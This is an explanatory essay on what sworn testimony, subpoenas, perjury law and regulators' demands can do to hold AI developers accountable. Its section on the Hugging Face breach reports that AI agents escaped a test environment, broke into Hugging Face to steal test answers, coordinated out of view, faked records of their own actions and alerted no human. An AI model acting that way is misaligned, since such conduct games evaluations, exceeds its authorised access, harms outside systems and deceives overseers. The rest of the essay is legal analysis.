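# What sworn testimony can and cannot do to hold AI developers accountable

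## What an oath adds to a company's word

Sworn testimony is a statement that someone makes after an oath or affirmation to tell the truth, or signs under penalty of perjury. In the United States, courts, federal agencies and congressional committees all take it. A witness commits perjury, a federal crime, by wilfully stating under oath something material that the witness does not believe to be true. A statement is material if it could influence the decision of the body that hears it. Since 2023, lawmakers and litigants have sought sworn testimony from the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

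On 29 July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to senators in private. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman was not under oath, and because the conversation was private, people outside the room have no text to compare with later events.

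Eleven weeks before that, on 12 May, Altman had answered questions under oath in a federal court in Oakland, where Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing him and the company for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I think so," Altman said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and he deflected most of the questions that followed. The oath did not make him noticeably more forthcoming, but it did give Molo sworn statements to challenge him with. Four former colleagues had already testified under oath that Altman had lied to them, misled them or deceived them, and the jury could weigh his denial against their accounts. Molo also raised Altman's sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and put it to him that he had left out an indirect interest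 held through another company.

### Where people take an oath

An executive who testifies before Congress may not be under oath. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, swore in Altman and the two other witnesses and remarked that the Judiciary Committee customarily does so, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). But the Congressional Research Service (2010) noted that most House committees rarely require an oath, and that sworn testimony seems to be more common at investigative hearings.

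Private testimony is often unsworn, but it can also be given under oath, just as public testimony can be unsworn. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, answered questions from House members behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes that session as "conducted under oath". He testified publicly two days later, according to ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026).

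A deposition is sworn questioning outside a courtroom or hearing room, with a transcript or a recording. In a lawsuit, each side's lawyers ask the questions before trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a video deposition in the Musk case, and Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported her saying that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review. Congressional committees can take depositions too, and in the House a committee's own lawyers may do so with no member present. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) lists speed and confidentiality among the advantages, and suggests that witnesses may answer more frankly in private than at a public hearing. If that is right, the senators who met Altman in July may have heard more than they would have in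 a televised hearing, though they could do less with it.

Federal agencies also take testimony. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue a civil investigative demand, an order similar to a subpoena, to obtain documents or sworn answers before suing anyone. An ordinary interview with federal investigators may not be under oath, but 18 U.S.C. 1001 still makes it a crime to knowingly make a material false statement to the federal government.

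A company can also make a sworn statement in writing, without a notary. Wherever federal law requires or permits a sworn written statement, *28 U.S. Code § 1746* gives the same force to a signed and dated one that its author declares true "under penalty of perjury." Depositions and oaths of office are among the exceptions. Prosecutors can charge perjury over such a declaration even where the law never required an oath, according to *Perjury Cases*, an archived part of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. This is by some way the easiest form of sworn statement to make, and an agency could ask for one with almost any factual claim in a filing. But a company probably cannot turn a blog post into sworn testimony by adding the phrase, because no federal law requires or permits a sworn statement there.

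### What companies say without one

Most public knowledge of what happens inside frontier developers comes from unsworn statements. The companies publish blog posts and system cards (documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and known risks). They also reply to letters from lawmakers and give briefings.

There were examples of nearly all of these in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic published a review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, in which it had found three incidents of its models reaching the open internet. Meta disclosed a breach on 5 August. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026) said that every fact Congress was asking about had arrived in a blog post from the company responsible. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, so that is slightly too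 strong, but it holds for details such as Anthropic's count of three incidents, for which outsiders had only the company's word.

Letters did little better. On 10 August, 29 members of Congress led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions, and a similar group wrote to Anthropic. The signatories could not compel answers, but both companies replied. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, Casar called both replies "insufficient", saying that neither company had released its logs and that Anthropic had not addressed how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

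It is also unclear whether a lie in such a reply would be a crime. Since 1996 the false-statement offence has covered statements to Congress in any investigation or review that a committee, subcommittee or office of Congress conducts under its own authority. Casar's letters came from individual members acting without a committee, so a false answer may well fall outside the statute. A lie told to senators in a private conversation may also fall outside it, unless the conversation is part of a committee's inquiry. Other laws, chiefly those against deceiving consumers and investors, do cover unsworn statements, but they have different tests and different enforcers.

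A company sometimes makes nearly the same claim with and without an oath. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it told the public that it had spent six months making the model safer. Two months later, Altman told the Senate under oath that the company had spent over six months on evaluations, testing for dangerous capabilities and "external red teaming", in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. The claim had barely changed, but a named person had now vouched for it and could be prosecuted if he knew it was false, though not if he had made an honest mistake.

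### Four tests of accountability

People who call for executives to testify usually want "accountability", and the word covers several things that can come apart. Four tests keep them separate:

1. Can someone compel an answer? An invitation does not pass. Altman declined one to a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, whom Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported. A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, passes if someone is willing to enforce it.
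2. Can someone punish a false answer? This requires a law that covers the statement, and also an answer definite enough for a prosecutor to prove it false.
3. Can the answer help to impose a penalty for the underlying conduct? Here the answer serves as evidence, and a truthful one is often the more useful.
4. Does conduct change? The company has to do something differently afterwards, and somebody has to be able to tell.

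Huang's interview shows that a witness can answer questions under oath while saying very little that anyone could show to be false. Members of two House panels, the Foreign Affairs Committee and a select committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), questioned him for nearly 12 hours, and the transcript runs to 253 pages. He said "I do not recall" 138 times, or about once every two pages, by the count in NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). To punish one of those answers, a prosecutor would have to prove that he did remember.

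The test of conduct is the hardest to apply, because companies change their behaviour for many reasons at once. A developer that tightens its test environments after a breach may be responding to the prospect of a hearing, to its customers, or to the breach itself.

### Punishing a lie and punishing conduct

An oath exposes a witness to punishment for lying, but not for the conduct the witness describes. At the September hearing Chris Painter, president of METR, an independent evaluator that tests AI models and examines developers' safety practices, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. If an OpenAI executive truthfully confirmed this under oath, the testimony would not be perjury. Whether OpenAI owed anybody money or had committed an offence would depend entirely on other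 law.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, reviewed that other law for the same subcommittee. He thought state negligence claims, product-liability claims, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices might apply to the incident. Criminal statutes fit badly because they traditionally require proof of human intent, and here software agents did the breaking in. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Hawley put the idea more bluntly: "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order against unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

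Sworn answers can serve as evidence in cases like these. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and an executive's account of who knew about a weakness, and when, bears directly on that. But the law must already impose that duty. If no law forbids the conduct, an executive who admits to it faces no penalty, though one who falsely denies it under oath could go to prison for lying. Calls for testimony therefore cannot replace calls for rules.

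### Who can act on it

Only prosecutors can charge perjury, which in the federal system means the Justice Department. A committee that believes a witness lied can only refer the matter to the department. Regulators such as the FTC can use sworn answers to decide whether to open a case, and later to prove it. Private plaintiffs can use a lawsuit to question executives at length and confront them with what they said elsewhere, as Molo did.

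Legislators can demand testimony, publish it and write new law in response, though the power to demand it depends on holding the majority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) noted that Democrats gain control of both chambers, and of the subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. Investors have blunter tools. They can refuse to buy shares, sell those they hold, or sue if testimony shows that a company misled them. These tools carry more weight as developers prepare to sell shares to the public. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI firm were all moving towards doing so.

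### Theatre, or a record

The AI hearings have given a good deal of support to the view that hearings are theatre. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, called the 2023 session "chummy" and attributed this to a private dinner Altman had held with lawmakers. At that session, Altman asked for a federal agency to license powerful models. When he next testified, in May 2025, he warned senators against rules that would slow American companies down. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the questioning as largely deferential and noted that AI safety had almost disappeared from his testimony. When Senator Amy Klobuchar raised the models' errors, she seemed satisfied with the reply that "users are smart". An oath does not prevent any of this, because witnesses under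 oath can still change their minds about policy and give soft answers to soft questions.

The opposing view is that later enforcement needs a sworn public record, and that hearings are one of the few places to make one. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked the Speaker of the House in August 2026 for hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer under oath. The Supreme Court gave the reasoning in McGrain v. Daugherty (1927), a case about Congress's power to compel witnesses, when it observed that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete". The replies to Casar's letters, which were missing the logs, fit that description well enough. On this view, even a dull or friendly hearing can be worth holding, because nobody knows in advance which answer will matter.

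The 2023 hearing supports both camps. It was as gentle as West said, and it did not lead to a licensing agency. But it also produced Altman's answer about equity, which Molo read back to him three years later. The sceptics can fairly reply that Molo was using the answer to damage Altman's credibility in a dispute between founders, which is very different from a penalty for anything OpenAI's models had done.

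## Getting an AI executive to answer under oath

Molo could read back Altman's answer about equity because Altman had accepted an invitation to testify before the Senate in 2023. Most executives who testify before Congress are invited, and declining is legal. In early June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invited Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a hearing on AI on 11 June. He declined and offered to host lawmakers at the company's headquarters instead, as Stan reported in *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales* (2026). Huang then dined privately with Republican senators, and Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) that he could not find "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public".

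Six months later, Huang testified under oath before the same committee. By then, senators of both parties wanted to know how Nvidia's chips were reaching China and were asking about his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought some of them. He told the chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Congress had gained no new power over him between June and December, but refusing now carried much greater consequences, and this time the request came from the people who control subpoenas.

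### Subpoenas from Congress

Committees issue subpoenas, and in practice the majority party decides when. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, while most Senate committees require either the consent of the senior minority member or a vote. Minority members can write letters, hold press conferences and ask the chair to act, but they cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness, as The Next Web pointed out about the House Democrats' request for hearings in August 2026.

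Committees often use the subpoena power as a threat. After Huang's December hearing, the Banking Committee had a subpoena ready for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he failed to appear voluntarily on 17 December. Most witnesses reach an agreement at that point, and lawyers negotiate the date, the topics and whether the session will be public.

A witness who thinks a congressional subpoena is improper usually cannot ask a judge to cancel it in advance. The Supreme Court held in Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund (1975) that the Constitution's protection for legislative work bars such suits against members of Congress and their committees. The witness has to refuse to comply, then raise the objection if Congress tries to punish the refusal.

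### Punishing a refusal

Refusing a congressional subpoena is a crime under 2 U.S.C. 192, punishable by one to twelve months in jail and a fine. The route to prosecution, set out in 2 U.S.C. 194, is long. The committee votes to report the refusal, the full House or Senate votes to hold the witness in contempt, and the presiding officer certifies the case to a federal prosecutor, "whose duty it shall be" to put it before a grand jury. The Justice Department still decides for itself whether to prosecute. After the House voted to hold two witnesses in contempt over its investigation of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the department charged Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, but declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff. Bannon received his subpoena in September 2021 and entered prison in July 2024. He never testified to the committee, and a sentence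 for criminal contempt does not require a witness to testify.

The Senate can also try to compel an answer by asking the federal district court in Washington, under 28 U.S.C. 1365, to order the witness to comply. If the witness disobeys the order, the judge can impose fines or jail until the witness gives in. The Senate's own lawyers bring the case, so the Justice Department has no say. The law covers company executives but not federal officials acting in their official capacity, an exclusion that would matter if Lutnick refused. The House has no such statute. It has sued without one, mostly against the executive branch, and those cases have been slow.

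Two company heads have tested these methods in the past decade. Ralph de la Torre ran Steward Health Care, a hospital chain that went bankrupt in 2024. The Senate health committee subpoenaed him that July for a hearing on 12 September. His lawyers said the bankruptcy proceedings prevented him from discussing the matter, and he did not attend. A week later the committee voted 20 to 0 against him, and on 25 September the full Senate held him in criminal contempt by unanimous consent, its first such finding in more than 50 years. He left the company within days and sued the committee. No prosecution for contempt appears to have followed. The Senate acted quickly and unanimously but did not get a sworn answer.

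The Senate used the civil method against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage. Its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was examining how the site handled advertisements for sex trafficking, and it subpoenaed company records from him in October 2015. When he resisted, the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court. A judge ordered him to comply that August, and in September the Supreme Court declined to put the order on hold. The subcommittee then received more than a million pages of documents, which it used to conclude in a January 2017 report that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. At a hearing that month, Ferrer declined to answer questions on Fifth Amendment grounds.

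Backpage is the better precedent for anyone who wants to question an AI company, with two cautions. The Senate took about eleven months to get the company's records and fifteen to get Ferrer into the hearing room, even though no senator voted against enforcing the subpoena. The useful evidence came from the company's own files, and Ferrer's testimony added nothing to it. He pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2018, after a separate criminal investigation.

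### Agencies and state attorneys general

The FTC can use a civil investigative demand to compel an executive to testify under oath without a vote in Congress. A company that objects has at most 20 days to ask the commission to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it, and only someone who disobeys the court's order risks contempt. Testimony may come within weeks if the company cooperates, but a company that resists can delay it by many months.

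FTC staff question witnesses in private, and the law restricts what the agency may release, although it can give material to a congressional committee that asks for it. An executive may therefore have given a full and damning sworn account that the public cannot read until a lawsuit brings it out.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer-protection and fraud laws, and they enforce them in state courts. In the best-known use against the head of a company, New York's attorney general subpoenaed Donald Trump in December 2021, when he was out of office, while investigating his company's property valuations. A judge ordered him to testify in February 2022 and later fined him $10,000 a day for a time over missing documents. He sat for questioning that August, eight months after the subpoena, and declined to answer more than 400 times.

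In the summer of 2026, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep every record of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web. Such a demand makes it risky for a company to delete anything, which helps whoever later questions its executives, but it does not itself produce testimony.

### Depositions, and the rule that protects the boss

Private plaintiffs can compel testimony too, once a judge allows their lawsuit to proceed. In federal court, a deposition normally lasts one day of seven hours. If an executive of a company in the case fails to attend, the judge can make the company pay costs, treat disputed facts as proved against it, or enter judgment for the other side. These are heavier penalties than most committees can threaten. But lawsuits are slow. Musk brought his federal case against OpenAI in August 2024, and Altman testified to the jury 21 months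 later.

Chief executives have a special defence against being questioned under oath, usually called the apex rule. Their lawyers argue that plaintiffs want to question the most famous person in the company mostly to annoy them, and should try lower-ranking employees first. Many courts accept this unless the executive has first-hand knowledge that nobody else can supply. Others are sceptical. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in Serrano v. Cintas (2012) that a judge should not presume that testifying would cause harm merely because the witness is senior.

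The defence is weaker in AI companies than in most large firms, since their leaders make many of the important technical and safety decisions themselves. In Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright suit over the books Meta used to train its models, the company tried in 2024 to prevent a deposition of Mark Zuckerberg. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused because the plaintiffs had presented evidence that Zuckerberg was the main decision-maker on Meta's generative AI. Whether the same reasoning would require Altman to testify about a failed test environment depends on what he knew while the test was running, and a plaintiff might need several other depositions to find out.

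### The Fifth Amendment and immunity

None of these routes can force people to incriminate themselves. The Fifth Amendment lets individuals refuse to answer, before a committee as well as in court, if the answer could reasonably help to build a criminal case against them. They cannot refuse merely because an answer would be embarrassing, reveal a trade secret or help the other side win a civil suit. Jurors in a civil case may hold a party's silence against that party, as the Supreme Court allowed in Baxter v. Palmigiano (1976), but jurors in a criminal trial may not.

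Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, as the Supreme Court held in Hale v. Henkel (1906). In Braswell v. United States (1988), it held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee. So a chief executive may stay silent about an internal message that the company has to produce. This is roughly what happened in the Backpage inquiry.

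Lawmakers can unintentionally make it easier for a witness to justify silence. In September 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman that the break-ins by OpenAI's agents "could be considered a federal crime", and a careful defence lawyer would probably quote him. Ohm thought the criminal statutes were a poor fit, but a witness can claim the right to silence without being guilty or even likely to face charges.

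Congress can override a witness's Fifth Amendment refusal to answer by granting immunity. Two-thirds of a committee must vote for it, and a court then orders the witness to testify. Prosecutors cannot use the testimony or anything they learn from it against that witness, except in a case for lying under the order. In theory, they can still prosecute the witness with evidence they obtained independently.

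Oliver North's case shows how hard it is to prosecute someone who has testified under immunity. North, a White House aide, had helped run the secret sale of arms to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. He testified to Congress under immunity in July 1987, on national television. A jury convicted him of three felonies in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside the next year because witnesses at his trial had seen or heard his testimony and it might have shaped their own. The prosecutors had avoided the testimony, but they could not prove that it had not affected their witnesses, and they dropped the case in 1991. A committee that immunised the head of an AI company for a televised hearing would run the same risk, since almost every later witness would be a colleague who had watched.

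### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to test how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents running on these models went looking for the answers to the test. They used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure to reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face, which they apparently expected to hold the answers, and took test solutions from a live database. About 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Some faked records of their own actions, and none alerted a human. Agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible,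 and OpenAI admitted five days later that they were its own.

### Letters and replies

Congress responded mostly by letter. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Altman for a briefing on 3 August. Casar, Matsui and their colleagues sent their 23 questions a week later, with a deadline of 24 August. Several were factual questions with short answers, such as how many times in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

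OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Casar (2026) answered two days later with a list of what was still missing. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but had not said how many there were. It had not addressed reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and it had not named any government agency that it had told. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, though he could not enforce that deadline either.

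Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, and he asked how the company had failed to notice. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with 16 questions and a demand for internal documents by 1 October. He accused the company of withholding important details from its own report, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

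The letters from Casar and Blumenthal differ on what period the outside investigators could examine. Casar wrote that it ran from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal, relying on *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had let them see data for a single week. The right OpenAI employee could have settled the disagreement by answering one question under oath.

By early December 2026, these requests had not produced a public sworn answer from Altman or from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hawley was in the best position to get one because he was a chairman in the majority party, but he held his September hearing without Altman.

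### The Australian inquiry

Australian senators had the same trouble from overseas. In late September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI had taken almost three months to report it. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens asked Altman and Amodei to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, said, "This can’t all be done behind closed doors" (Stan, 2026, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*).

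Neither Altman nor Amodei attended the Australian Senate's inquiry on AI. Both companies blamed the short notice, which was fair because the invitation had come only late the week before. Anthropic asked for another date and said it would send executives from the United States and Australia. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. That committee had not asked for Altman.

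An Australian Senate committee can summon people who are in Australia, and the Senate can jail a witness for contempt for up to six months, but it has no practical way to enforce a summons in California. Canadian legislators had the same problem in 2019, when Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg ignored a parliamentary committee's summons and the committee could do little more than leave a summons waiting for his next visit to Canada. A company with local staff and customers still has reasons to send a witness, but it can choose who testifies.

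### The FTC's demands

The only known orders to testify about AI safety incidents came from the FTC. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. It requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Because the agency asked for marketing materials, its legal theory would probably involve comparing what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew.

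On 26 October the agency went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that an FTC spokesperson said, without naming them, that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic was pitching its share sale to investors that day, and had already warned them to expect it to face more government scrutiny than its rivals. The FTC has not since announced a completed interview or a lawsuit, but it takes testimony in private, so some of these executives may already have testified.

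The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a body President Trump set up to deal with AI companies. His dual role changes how Anthropic's warning to investors reads. A regulator that can question executives in secret, under oath and without a lawsuit can use that power to find out what went wrong in a test, but also to make life hard for a company the White House dislikes. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening until the agency brings a case or drops the matter.

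### After 3 January 2027

When Democrats take over the committees, the people who wrote most of these letters will be able to issue subpoenas or will serve on a committee with someone who can. Casar's request for hearings will go to Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, instead of Mike Johnson. Warren is in line to lead the Banking Committee. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the panel that pursued Backpage, and its chair can issue subpoenas unusually freely.

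Their stated plans focus more on Nvidia. Hendrix and Jackson quoted Jeffries promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department, and Senator Andy Kim calling for Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary to testify under oath. OpenAI and Anthropic may come later. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairs will have to issue their own, but the Senate does not have to reissue its subpoenas.

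Criminal contempt will depend on the Justice Department, which will still be under the Trump administration, so the Senate's civil route is the more credible threat. If the case moved at the same pace as Backpage's, a company that received a subpoena in February 2027 and fought it all the way would hand over its documents around the start of 2028, and its chief executive would face senators that spring. Few companies would want to spend a year in court only to testify anyway, especially while selling shares, and most would probably agree to testify on negotiated terms.

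### Briefings and reports instead

AI companies can make a reasonable case that sworn testimony is the wrong tool for investigating a breach. When Hawley announced his investigation, OpenAI answered that it had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility and probably sooner than a contested subpoena would have produced testimony. Anyone can read a published report, and engineers can check it against their own systems, whereas an executive testifying with lawsuits pending will say only what the lawyers allow. Some details of a breach are dangerous to publish while other companies still run the vulnerable software, but a private briefing can cover them safely.

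Casar replied that the company chooses what goes into such a report. He objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not public release. His strongest point was that the breach had turned out to be far larger than OpenAI first suggested. Congress learned the scale in stages, from the company and from people the company had let in, and could not tell whether there was more to come. A private briefing, like Altman's in July, also leaves nothing to quote later. None of this shows that OpenAI lied, and an honest company investigating its own failure would also revise its numbers upwards.

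Questioning the chief executive does not solve the problem by itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee interviewed Nvidia's Jensen Huang for a whole day, after he had, by its count, 27 days to prepare. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) includes the chairmen's complaint about "his inability to recall basic facts". He may have been evading their questions, but the head of a company that size may also not remember such numbers.

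In a federal civil lawsuit, Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party depose the company itself. The party lists the topics in advance, and the company must send someone who has prepared to testify about them. The FTC can question a company in much the same way, and it can also require written answers under oath. For a question such as how many times a model left its authorised environment in the past year, a sworn number from the security team would be more useful than questioning Altman.

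## When a false answer is a crime, and how to ask so that it can be proved

The security engineer who swore to that number would take a personal risk, but a narrower one than people often suppose. Being wrong under oath is not by itself a crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer knew the number was wrong and that the statement fell within one of four federal statutes.

| Offence | Where it applies | Oath needed | What the prosecutor must prove |
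|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury, 18 U.S.C. 1621 | Wherever federal law authorises an oath, including committee hearings and FTC interviews, and in declarations under penalty of perjury | Yes | The speaker wilfully stated something material without believing it to be true |
| False declarations, 18 U.S.C. 1623 | Federal courts and grand juries, including depositions in federal lawsuits | Yes | The speaker knowingly made a material statement that was false |
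| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Dealings with the federal government, with limits for courts and Congress | No | The speaker knowingly and wilfully lied about something material, or hid it by a trick or scheme |
| Obstruction, 18 U.S.C. 1505 | Pending agency proceedings and congressional inquiries | No | The speaker corruptly obstructed the proceeding or inquiry, or tried to |

Each offence carries up to five years in prison, or more in a few cases such as those involving terrorism, and a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual. The materiality requirement is easy to meet, and a witness can commit perjury even if the committee did not believe the lie.

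Section 1623 is the easiest of the four for a prosecutor to use, but it does not cover testimony to Congress. If a witness makes two sworn statements in federal court proceedings that cannot both be true, the prosecutor need not prove which one was the lie. The witness can sometimes avoid prosecution by admitting the falsehood in the same proceeding before it has done harm or come to light. A witness who lies to a committee does not have this defense, though an early correction makes it harder to prove that the lie was deliberate.

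In matters before Congress, the false-statement offence covers only certain official filings and official investigations, so it matters who signs a letter. In a letter of 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman that it was investigating conflicts of interest at nonprofits that invest in companies. It asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and a briefing from the officer who oversees them. Although the briefing was voluntary and unsworn, a lie in it would probably be a crime because a committee was conducting the investigation, whereas a lie in OpenAI's reply to Casar probably would not be.

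### Witnesses and quorums

Perjury before Congress is now easier to prove than the old two-witness rule suggests. Under that rule, one witness's testimony is not enough to convict someone under section 1621 unless a second witness or independent evidence supports it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Weiler v. United States (1945). The rule does not apply to sections 1623 or 1001. Even under section 1621, the Court held in United States v. Wood (1840) that a defendant's own letters could prove a false oath without a live witness. If an AI company's staff discuss everything in chat channels, the head of the company has probably written many messages that could be used the same way.

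The other rule is that a false answer to a committee is perjury only if a quorum is present when the witness gives it. Harold Christoffel, a union leader, told a House committee in 1947 that he was not a Communist, and a jury convicted him of perjury. In Christoffel v. United States (1949) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Perjury requires a "competent tribunal", and the jury had been free to convict even if the committee had lost its quorum by the time he answered. Prosecutors tried him again, proved the quorum and won. Both chambers have since let committees set very low quorums for hearing testimony. The House minimum is two members, and the Senate Judiciary Committee needs only one senator.

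### True answers that mislead

The literal-truth defence is a much bigger obstacle. After the film producer Samuel Bronston's company went bankrupt, a lawyer for its creditors asked him under oath at a hearing whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and his answer steered the lawyer away from it.

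A jury convicted Bronston, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in Bronston v. United States (1973). It held that an answer that is true as worded is not perjury, even if the witness gives it in order to mislead. The questioner is responsible for spotting the evasion and asking again. Experienced trial lawyers can usually do this, but a senator who has five minutes and a prepared list of questions, and who wants news coverage, often does not.

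Some evasive witnesses are still at risk. If a question has an ordinary meaning and the answer is false on that meaning, a jury may decide how the witness understood it. The obstruction statute, section 1505, may reach further. In 1991 an appeals court overturned the convictions of John Poindexter, a national security adviser caught up in the Iran-Contra affair, partly because it found the statute's word "corruptly" too vague to cover lying to Congress. In 1996 Congress defined the word to include making a "false or misleading statement" with an improper purpose. Under that wording, a true but misleading answer to a committee could be obstruction. Prosecutors have seldom tried to convict anyone for such an answer alone, and a court might not let them.

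### The record of prosecutions

P.J. Meitl's *The Perjury Paradox*, a 2007 law review study, found only six convictions since the 1940s for perjury or related offences over statements to Congress. Nobody knows how many witnesses lied, so we can't calculate the share of lying witnesses who were convicted, but committees heard many thousands of people in those years.

The best-known trial since then ended in an acquittal. Roger Clemens, a star baseball pitcher, told a House committee under oath in February 2008 that he had never taken steroids or human growth hormone. Two weeks later the committee's chairman and its senior Republican asked the Justice Department to investigate him, and prosecutors charged him in 2010. Their case relied on his former trainer, who said he had injected Clemens with the drugs and whom the defence called a liar. A former teammate, who had recalled Clemens mentioning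 the hormone, conceded on the stand that he might have misheard. The first trial ended in a mistrial because of a prosecution error, and in 2012 a second jury cleared Clemens on every count.

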